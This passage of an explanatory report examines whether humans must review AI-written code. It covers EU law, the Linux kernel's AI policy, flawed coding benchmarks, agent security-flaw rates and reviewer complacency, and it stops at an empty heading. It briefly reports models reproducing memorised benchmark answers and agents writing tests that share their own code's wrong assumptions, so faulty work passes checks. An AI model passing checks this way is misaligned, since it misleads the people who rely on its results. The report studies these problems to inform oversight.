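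The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include coding agents. An overtime calculator that applies fixed rules isn't normally an AI system, whether a person or an agent wrote it, because the Act's definition depends on whether the system infers how to produce its output. (One explanatory passage excludes systems whose rules were defined only by natural persons, so the answer is slightly less certain when an agent wrote the rules.) If the payroll company used AI to assign night shifts according to workers' individual behaviour, that system would probably be high-risk. Article 14 would then require that a manager be able to oversee the assignments, but not that anyone read the source code.

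The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, requires makers to test and review their products' security regularly, but it doesn't require a human to read the code. These duties and most of the others begin on 11 December 2027, though makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. A maker that breaches the main duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

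The new Product Liability Directive deals only with liability, so it doesn't require a person to approve code. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability on the grounds that an agent wrote the code and nobody understood it.

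The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It would help a patient injured by a faulty infusion pump, but the underpaid night workers would have to rely on employment law.

### Liability when nobody read the code

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a February 2026 article from Stanford Law School, examines the security company StrongDM, whose rules forbid human code review. The article discusses who would be liable if one of StrongDM's products failed because of an error that nobody had seen: the engineers who designed the process, the supplier of the AI model, or the company that sold the product. It argues that product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties all developed without considering software that no person had reviewed.

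The directive resolves much of this for injured consumers in the EU, because the manufacturer is liable whether or not anyone read the code and can't contract out of that liability. The article's argument is stronger for sales between businesses. Vendors still use the contract terms they used when people wrote and reviewed every line, and those terms disclaim nearly everything. Even if a vendor discloses that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, the customer has no accepted standard for judging whether that was enough. According to the article, insurers don't have a category for such software either. A business that buys it may therefore bear most of the risk of code that neither side has read.

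### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Its rules on AI have no legal force outside the project, but contributors who break them might not get their code merged.

Each contribution to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make the certification. It also requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, from the same documentation, adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers, who decide what enters each part of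 the kernel, may reject the work without reviewing it in detail.

The policy requires the submitter to read the code and take responsibility for it. Independent checking is separate, and other developers who do it can add a "Reviewed-by" line.

The Linux kernel project depends largely on contributors' honesty. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer who drafted the policy after a 2025 meeting of maintainers made no commitment to enforce it. The policy also calls for contributors to label AI-assisted work, but at least one maintainer was removing the label before accepting changes, according to *coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026), a July proposal to simplify the label. Maintainers can't see whether a contributor read the code, but they can ask the contributor to explain how it works.

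### Whether a signature adds any safety

Critics of mandatory approval argue that a signature from someone who doesn't understand the change adds a person to blame but prevents no defects. In the earlier formula, that approver's human detection rate, *h*, is close to zero, so the review takes time and prevents almost no harm. Regulators accept part of this argument. EASA warns in its September paper that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts and the ability to override among the things that make the role workable.

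Suppose a payroll company requires one engineer to approve 60 agent-written changes in a six-hour day. She has six minutes for each, and her manager expects her to approve all of them. The critics are right about this arrangement. It may even make the software less safe, because colleagues who see that she approved a change may check it less carefully.

Now suppose that she can refuse to sign, limit the day's changes to ten, or require each one to include a test whose expected answer came from the payroll department. She has a reason to use these powers because she must answer for the result. Agents may then submit fewer bad changes, which would lower the error rate, *p*, and the tests may catch more of them, which would raise the automated detection rate, *a*. Her signature can therefore help even if she spots few defects herself.

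Responsibility therefore helps most when it falls on someone who can change how the work is done. The EU directive places it on the manufacturer, which decides how many reviewers to hire and how much to test. The kernel project places it on the submitter, who decides whether to send the code. A company that places it on an employee who has six minutes per change shifts the blame to someone who can do little about the risk.

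A company can check which of these arrangements it has. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the code. The company could also pick a few approved changes each month and ask the approvers to explain them. If approvals take ten seconds, never lead to a correction and come from people who can't explain the code, the company should set *h* to zero when it estimates how many defects will escape. It may still need the signatures to satisfy a rule.

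## Measuring how often AI-written code is wrong

If an approver catches nothing, the number of faults that reach users depends on how many the agent makes and how many the automated checks stop. The error rate, *p*, measures how often the agent makes serious defects, before any checks. Quoted figures for *p* range from about 1% to more than 80%, and they can all be accurate because they measure different things.

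| Measure | Faults it misses | What it counts besides serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | Anything the tests don't look for | Correct code that a badly written test rejects |
| Security flaws | Wrong results, lost data, and flaws nobody tried to exploit | Flaws that no attacker could reach in practice |
| Changes a maintainer would reject | Faults the maintainer overlooks | Untidy style, duplicates, features nobody wanted |
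| Reverted changes | Faults nobody noticed, or that someone corrected with a further edit | Changes that a team undid because its plans changed |
| Production incidents | Quiet errors such as underpaid overtime | Failures of hardware or suppliers |

### Failed tests

Most claims about AI coding ability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether its change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, gives the leading score as 97% on 1 September 2026. This does not mean that AI-written code has an error rate of 3%.

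OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) shows why this doesn't work. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For example, one set required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

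The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for certain tasks, presumably because the projects are public and were in their training data. The size of this effect is hard to measure, but a system that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the about 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memorized answers probably explain part of that result.

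OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark also. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the label that human engineers chose most often was "low coverage", meaning that the tests could pass an incomplete fix.

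Strict tests make agents look worse than they are, while weak tests and leaked answers make them look better, so no single correction turns a benchmark score into an error rate. Even a flawless benchmark would measure how often an agent fails at the benchmark's tasks, not at the tasks a particular team gives it. It would also count all failures alike, although an agent that fails 20% of its tasks in obvious ways could be safer to use than one that fails 5% of them quietly. Developers quickly notice a change that doesn't compile, but they can miss a serious defect, such as a payroll change that compiles, passes its tests and underpays night-shift workers.

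### Changes that a maintainer would reject

One way to find errors that tests miss is to have a project's maintainers review code that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told which changes came from an AI system.

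The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted 68% as a full score. A model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores from the maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

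Only some of the rejected changes were faulty. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and many of the reasons concerned code quality, such as code that was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. In other cases, the change didn't fix the bug or it broke something else. Those cases matter most for *p*, because they show that faulty code can pass tests that experts have written and checked.

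The experiment also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix the problems behind many of the complaints. The study is good evidence that maintainers see problems that tests miss, but poor evidence of how often today's agents get things wrong.

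The maintainers turned down 32% of the human fixes, even though the projects had already accepted them. This result deserves as much attention as the AI result, because a study without a human comparison could not have distinguished this level of disagreement from bad programming.

Acceptance rates on real projects have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers about 212,000 pull requests involving the files that set up servers and networks. Within the same repository (a project's store of code), projects merged changes from undisclosed agents 2.1 percentage points less often than human changes, and changes from disclosed agents 8.4 points less often. Reviewers may be harsher on code they know to be AI-written, or the two groups of changes may differ in some other way. When all repositories are pooled, projects merged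 changes from undisclosed agents 1.6 points more often than human changes, apparently because those agents work more in repositories that accept most changes.

Refusals also happen for reasons unrelated to faults. In the same study, an estimated 28.7% of the refused human changes were never meant to be merged, compared with 3.4% of those from undisclosed agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual analysis of rejected agent changes. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the program no longer built or passed its tests.

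A maintainer's acceptance doesn't guarantee that a change works either. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers measured 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to speed up programs. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The researchers could check the tests for 28 of the changes against the old code. For 17 of those, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown whether the change worked.

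### Security flaws in working code

Code that works can still be insecure. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by an early version of GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues later found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. Both studies used AI systems that are now several generations old.

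*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It began with 150 vulnerabilities from real software, in seven programming languages. For each one, the researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked an agent to write it again at three scales, making 450 tasks in all: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the result worked, and a second set attacked the running program.

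| Model | Worked | Worked and was secure | Secure share of the results that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, all using files from an honest user, and while running them it found and fixed a problem with corrupted archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But the code read uploaded files with a library's default loader, which lets a file create arbitrary objects on the server, and all four attacks tried against it succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's safe loader, which blocks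 the attacks.

Agents often seem to miss security requirements that the task leaves unstated. *SecureVibe* (2026) studied how to train agents to write safer code, and found that the agent that produced insecure results was less than half as likely to plan and test for such requirements. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on flaws that careful programming prevents anyway, such as reading past the end of a list, but only 34.3% of those attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. Agents almost always failed when the defence depended on an unwritten policy. For example, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded when the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. A payroll agent has the same difficulty if nobody tells it that a manager may see only her own department's pay.

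The three-quarters rate of security holes can't be applied to AI-written changes in general, because every task came from code where a real project had been vulnerable, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. Most changes to a payroll program don't touch such code. If one change in 50 did (an invented figure), and the agent left a hole in three-quarters of those, 1.5% of all changes would contain a security flaw. That is a fiftieth of the headline figure, though still high for software that holds bank details.

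The study also has no human baseline. People wrote the vulnerable original in every case, so the benchmark can't show whether a human programmer with the same instructions would do better. (One possible bias seems not to have mattered much. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the research and its model helped to write the tests, but that model came third.)

The results provide some evidence about correlated errors. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six models produced code that both worked and was secure. In one of these tasks, the program had to fetch a file from an address that a user supplied. All six models wrote code that would read any file on the server, including private ones.

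### Reverted changes

A revert undoes an earlier edit. Reverts are easy to count, and each one suggests that somebody regretted the edit. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted 1.1% of commits (saved sets of edits) by the agent Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human commits. The revert rate was 82% below the human rate for another tool, Aider, and 34% above it for the agent OpenHands.

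These rates describe code that had already entered the project after whatever checks the project applied, which limits how reassuring the low rates for some tools are. In the earlier formula, they are closer to *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), the share of changes whose defects escape, than to *p*. A low revert rate could mean that the agent writes good code or that reviewers remove its mistakes first, and these explanations have opposite implications for whether to keep the reviewers.

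If a team usually corrects faults with a new edit, counting reverts also misses most of the faults that somebody notices. Counting follow-up fixes is therefore a better measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which later edits changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but were more often corrections. Neither measure detects an error that nobody has noticed. If the midnight overtime bug goes undiscovered for two years, the change that caused it counts as a success for all that time.

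The comparison also depends on the size of each change. In a small sample from the same projects, OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines and human commits added 28. If an agent does twice as much work per change than a human would, but its changes are reverted at the same rate, it has fewer reverts for the same amount of work.

### Production incidents

Incidents in live software come closest to the harm a company cares about, but the most quoted figures on them come from a weak source. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) is a survey of 200 American managers and executives whose organisations use AI to develop software. Of these respondents, 82% reported at least one production problem from AI-generated code in the previous six months, and 78% said production incidents had increased over the past year. Yet 94% rated AI-generated code as higher in quality than human-written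 code.

New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, and all the respondents had a say in buying software, which is a reason for caution. The larger problem is that the survey collected managers' impressions and didn't count incidents. The 82% would include both a company with one failure in 50,000 changes and a company with one failure in 200. The survey also gives no comparable figure for human-written code, which has caused production failures for decades.

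The rise in incidents is also ambiguous. If agents double the number of changes and each change is a quarter less likely to be bad, the number of bad changes still rises by half. The managers could therefore be right about both the quality of the code and the incidents.

New Relic's report states that AI-generated code introduces about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues as peer-reviewed human code, and links to a white paper by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then attributed a figure of "close to twice as many" to the New Relic study. New Relic's survey did not measure this, but a reader who saw the claim in both places might take it for two independent findings.

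### What the error rate depends on

Even a perfectly measured single value of *p* for all AI-written code would be of little use, because the error rate varies with the task.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task involves *k* separate decisions, and each has a probability *e* of introducing a serious defect that the agent doesn't correct, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If *e* is 0.1% (an invented figure), a change with 20 decisions has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect, and one with 200 decisions has an 18% chance. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent, which real ones aren't, but the evidence also shows larger tasks failing more often. When Wu and colleagues moved from filling in functions (a median of 94 lines) to rebuilding part of a program (2,480 lines), the share of results that worked fell from 93.3% to 88.7% for Claude Fable 5 and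 from 84.0% to 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Among the results that worked, however, the share that were secure stayed about the same or rose. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) found that AI systems were most trustworthy when repairing a single file and least trustworthy when repairing a whole project. Splitting a job into ten small changes will lower *p* for each change, but it may not lower the total number of defects.

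Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence that asked for secure code. The share of results that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and by 16 to 17 points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. The extra sentence did almost nothing for flaws that depend on an unstated policy, since a general request for secure code doesn't specify who may see what. A team that writes such rules into its requests may therefore gain more than one that only asks for secure code, although this experiment didn't test that.

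The age of the codebase probably matters, but there is little evidence. Old programs contain rules that nobody wrote down, such as a special overtime rate for one factory, and may also contain old mistakes that an agent copies. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap makes an agent more likely to reproduce the original flaw. GPT-5.6-Sol's results fit this idea, since 20.0% were working and secure when it filled gaps, compared with 30.7% when it rebuilt the larger section. But three of the other models did slightly or clearly worse on the larger job, partly because less of their code worked. The experiment also didn't compare old programs with new ones. Results from a newer program may not apply to a twenty-year-old payroll system.

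Newer models generally do better, but how much better depends on whether insecure code is counted as a share of all attempts or only of those that work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the agent that completed the most tasks produced working code for 57% of them, and 79.3% of that code was insecure, so about 45% of all its attempts worked but were insecure. On the same benchmark in 2026, Kadam found that about 40% of leading agents' attempts worked but were insecure. That is a small drop as a share of all attempts, but if the newer agents complete, say, 80% of the tasks, the insecure share of their working code has fallen from about four-fifths to half. Kadam also found that security improved with general capability across thirteen current models.

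Models do much better when their only task is to find flaws. In *CWE-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to find and repair vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in real projects, and it succeeded on 67% of tasks at the first attempt. An agent can evidently recognize a kind of flaw and still write it when working on something else.

### How a team can estimate its own rate

Published error rates come from other people's tasks, so a team that wants to use the error rate *p* in a decision has to measure it on its own tasks. The team also needs the human error rate for comparison, because an agent that makes serious mistakes in 2% of changes may still make fewer than people do.

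1. Write down what counts as a serious defect before looking at any code. For payroll, this might be any wrong payslip and any exposure of personal data.
2. Draw a random sample of agent-written changes and another of human-written ones, from the same repository and months and for similar kinds of task. Use the version that the author first submitted, and include changes that reviewers later rejected. A sample of merged changes would leave out the mistakes that the checks caught.
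3. Remove the names and labels and mix the two samples, as METR did.
4. Have two people examine each change separately, with as much time as they need. At least one should have domain expertise. They should also run the code on awkward inputs, such as a shift that crosses midnight when the clocks change, and try to break in.
5. Follow the merged changes for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and trace later fixes, reverts and incidents back to them. Count a fault if the first version already contained it. *Who Finishes the Job?* offers a model for this step: its researchers searched for fixes that followed merged agent changes, had people and an AI judge confirm them, and set them against a human baseline under the same conditions.
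6. Record the size of each change, the kind of task and the model version, and start a new count when the model changes.

If agents now write nearly all the code, the sample of human-written code may have to predate them. An older sample is better than no baseline, but its tasks may have been easier or harder than today's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team examines 300 changes of each kind and finds serious defects in 6 of the agent's and 3 of the humans'. The estimated rates are 2% and 1%. With so few defects, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3% for the agent and from about 0.2% to 2.9% for the humans, so the agent's true rate could easily be the lower of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2% and 1%, the team would need about 2,300 changes in each group.

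The examiners will also miss some defects, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many. If one examiner found five of the agent's six known defective changes and the other found four, including three of the same ones, then the second examiner caught three-fifths of what the first one found. Her four are then probably about three-fifths of the total, which would be 6.7. This estimate is too low if both examiners overlook the same kind of fault, as two programmers who have never worked on payroll probably would.

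Most teams can't examine 4,600 changes this closely, but they can focus on the parts of the system where a defect would do the most harm, or combine several months of samples as long as the model stays the same. They can also compare the two groups on all defects, including minor ones. Minor defects are more common, so a difference shows up sooner. This comparison is useful only if minor and serious defects rise and fall together, which may not be true of an agent that writes tidy code but misunderstands the overtime rules.

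The uncertainty matters most when it changes the decision. In the first worked example, an hour of reading cost $100 and, with *p* at 2%, saved an average of $150 per change. At the bottom of the interval, 0.7%, reading saves about $50, which is less than it costs. At the top, 4.3%, it saves more than $300. This team would have to examine more changes to determine from its own data whether reading is worthwhile. If an escaped defect cost $5 million instead of $50,000, reading would pay for itself at any value of *p* in the interval, so a rough estimate would be enough.

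## Measuring what a human reviewer catches

The example in which an hour of reading saved $150 assumed that a reviewer catches 30% of the serious defects that automated checks miss. This share is the human detection rate, *h*, and the 30% was invented, like the example's error rate. At 5% the same hour would save $25, and at 80% it would save $400. A company can't calculate *h* from its ordinary review records, because they leave out the defects that reviewers missed.

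### The record from human-written code

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan defined almost the same quantity, "error detection efficiency", as the number of errors an inspection finds divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Unlike *h*, it also counts minor errors. His inspections also came before testing, when the easy errors were still there.

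His highest figure comes from a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. Groups of three to five people inspected the design and later the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then found another 8 per thousand, and nobody found any more in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The inspections therefore caught 38 of every 46 known errors, or 82%. In a systems programming project, the two inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

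A single reviewer today is unlikely to reach 82%. That figure combines two inspections, one of which took place before any code existed. It also leaves out errors that nobody ever found, so the true share was probably lower. The inspections also took far more work than a modern review. A trained moderator ran each meeting, one participant paraphrased every piece of logic aloud, and the others had prepared and knew which kinds of error to look for. For systems programs, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparing and 150 for inspecting the code. At those rates, four people would need about 59 hours of combined working time to get through 1,000 lines, not counting corrections. He also found that most teams caught fewer errors after two hours, and advised at most two such sessions a day.

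*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that in Microsoft's lighter reviews, only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and fewer still to one that should block the change. At least half concerned long-term maintainability. As the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the 15% is a share of comments, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. The same is true of Bacchelli and Bird's 14%.

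The Microsoft figures are better evidence about how reviewers spend their effort. Most of their comments are about how easy the code will be to maintain, and these have some value but don't raise *h*. Developers also found a smaller share of the comments useful when their change was large, with a noticeable decline from about 20 changed files upwards.

### A company that tripled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens to review when AI writes most of the code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged changes per person within a year, and the company put no limit on their spending on AI tools.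 By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| What a change received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number by April 2026, for every 100 changes in early 2025 |
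|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 became about 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% | 39 became about 65 |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 50 became about 155 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 became about 99 |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 became about 260 |

The figures in the last column are the shares multiplied by the growth in volume, assuming that the starting shares held in early 2025. They suggest that people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, even though the share with comments nearly halved. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes as before without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

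Reviewers don't seem to have been especially careless with AI-written changes. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first review to merge, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The company coped by letting more changes bypass its reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some of them automatically.

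Projects on the public site GitHub appear to have moved the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. They warn that some of their findings reverse under equally reasonable choices in the analysis. For example, agent-written changes have either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer or as the author. The 14% figure is also little help in estimating *h*, since a change counts as reviewed however briefly somebody looked at it.

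### Why reverts did not rise

At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly as human review decreased. Perhaps reviewers had been preventing so few serious defects that reducing review did little harm. Or more defects may have reached users without raising the share of reverts.

The first explanation can be checked against the earlier formula. If people read only a share *c* of the changes, the share of all changes whose serious defects escape is

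*p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *ch*)

Suppose 1% of changes still contain a serious defect after automated checks (an invented figure), and reviewers actually read every change they approved. When *c* falls from 89% to 68%, escaped defects rise by 1% if *h* is 5%, by 9% if *h* is 30%, and by 58% if *h* is 80%. A steady revert rate is some evidence against a very high *h*, but the 9% rise expected when *h* is 30% would be easy to miss.

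Automated review also spread during the same months. If *h* is 30%, the automated detection rate, *a*, would only have to rise from 50% to 54% to cancel the loss. Even if *h* is 80%, a rise to 68% would be enough. The AI models also improved over the period, which may have lowered *p*. And if the company took its reviewers off the safest changes first, the result is very weak evidence of their value on the risky ones.

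One fact supports the second explanation. After developers adopted AI, the number of bug fixes each submitted grew to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level by April 2026, while changes of all kinds grew to 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones, but they checked whether developers had to go back and fix their own AI-written work. In the week after an AI-written change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. So these developers were busier in general, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

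That is reasonable evidence against a wave of faults that authors noticed and corrected within days. A payroll error that a customer reports in the third month, and that a different developer fixes, would not have counted. Besides faults that someone corrects with a new edit or that nobody has noticed, reverts can miss:

- security holes that no attacker has used;
- incidents that engineers end by switching off a feature or restoring data;
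- code that works but has become harder to understand and change;
- growth in the total, since a steady share of three times as many changes means three times as many reverts.

The revert measure here counts changes that undo earlier work but doesn't trace which change each one undid, so it also can't show whether an agent wrote the faulty code or whether a person had reviewed it.

He and colleagues seem right to take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A company that cut review and saw no rise in reverts would still not know its *h*.

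### Size, speed and plausible code

At that company, the average developer changed 12,505 lines in April 2026, up from 5,246 a month in early 2025. At 150 lines an hour, the rate of Fagan's systems inspections, one person would need 83 hours to read a colleague's output for the month, about half her working time. At the Aetna group's rate of 539 statements an hour, she would need 23 hours. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent on reviewing, or about 26 a month. In that time, she could read all of her colleague's output at the faster rate, but only if she did no preparation and the code needed no second reader. At the slower rate, she would read less than a third of it. This is a rough estimate, because some of the lines will be tests or repetitive edits that need less attention.

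At these speeds, the payroll engineer can review 15 to 54 lines in the six minutes available for each change. The median change at the company had 61 lines.

Developers report the same strain. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested agents for security flaws.) Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These self-reports can't be turned into a value for *h*, but each of these problems would lower it.

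Wrong code that looks right is especially hard to catch because reviewers often judge unfamiliar work by its surface. When a tired programmer gets an overtime rule wrong, clumsy names and a missing explanation may warn the reviewer. An agent can write the same wrong rule with clear names, a confident description and passing tests.

Knowing that an AI system wrote the code may not help reviewers much. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all of the code. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages when the code was complex. But the jumps between the points where their eyes rested were about as long as they were without the label, which suggests that they didn't read more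 closely. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers who believed that a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. Checking the tests won't reveal a mistake if the agent wrote them too and made the same wrong assumption in both places, such as that overtime resets at midnight.

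Engineers who review code carefully don't always supervise the agent as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a risky command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. Among the other respondents it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since a familiar command needs little checking. But respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than those who didn't for six of the seven types of action. A company with a high *h* for code could therefore still lose its payroll records because an engineer approved a command without reading it.

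### Why a better agent can make reviewers worse

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use *complacency* to mean checking an automated system less closely than its remaining faults warrant. Wu and colleagues draw on findings from this field that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to a warning each time it repeats. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, watching over a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching the failures that remain.

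The earlier invented figures illustrate the loss of practice. If a reviewer reads 2,200 changes a year, 2% of changes contain a serious defect, and automated checks catch half of those, then 22 of the changes she reads are defective. With *h* at 30%, she catches six or seven of them. After the agent improves to 1% and the checks to 80%, only four or five of her changes are defective, and she catches about one a year. She would then need unusual discipline to read every change as if it might be defective.

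*h* can fall when defects are rare, even if she stays alert. Suppose she notices a slightly odd date comparison, and such oddities appear in 60% of defective changes and 5% of sound ones (these figures are also invented). If 10% of the changes that reach her are defective, the oddity means a 57% chance of a serious defect, so she investigates. If only 1% are defective, the chance is 11%, and after a few false alarms she may let the next oddity pass. That might be the right decision if a defect would cost $500. But if it would cost $5 million, an 11% chance justifies days of investigation, and the habits she formed on ordinary changes would mislead her.

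Software can improve overall even when reviewers become complacent. If *h* halves to 15% in the example with the improved agent and checks, serious defects escape in 0.17% of changes, compared with 0.7% for the old agent and an attentive reviewer. But complacency makes the review less valuable. At $50,000 per escaped defect, review now saves $15 per change instead of $30. A manager who still assumes that *h* is 30% will think the reviewer catches twice as many defects as she does.

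Code review shows some sign of this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 GitHub users who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the agent-written changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on particular lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. The agent-written changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

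Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully she reads. Agents were improving during those months, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records showing that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often but interrupted it more often too, so their supervision may have changed form without becoming weaker.

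Review comments alone don't settle whether a reviewer's effort is fading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of this in the wording of reviews. Simple measures worked poorly because reviewers differ so much in what they write about, and because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer to begin with.

### Planting defects to measure *h*

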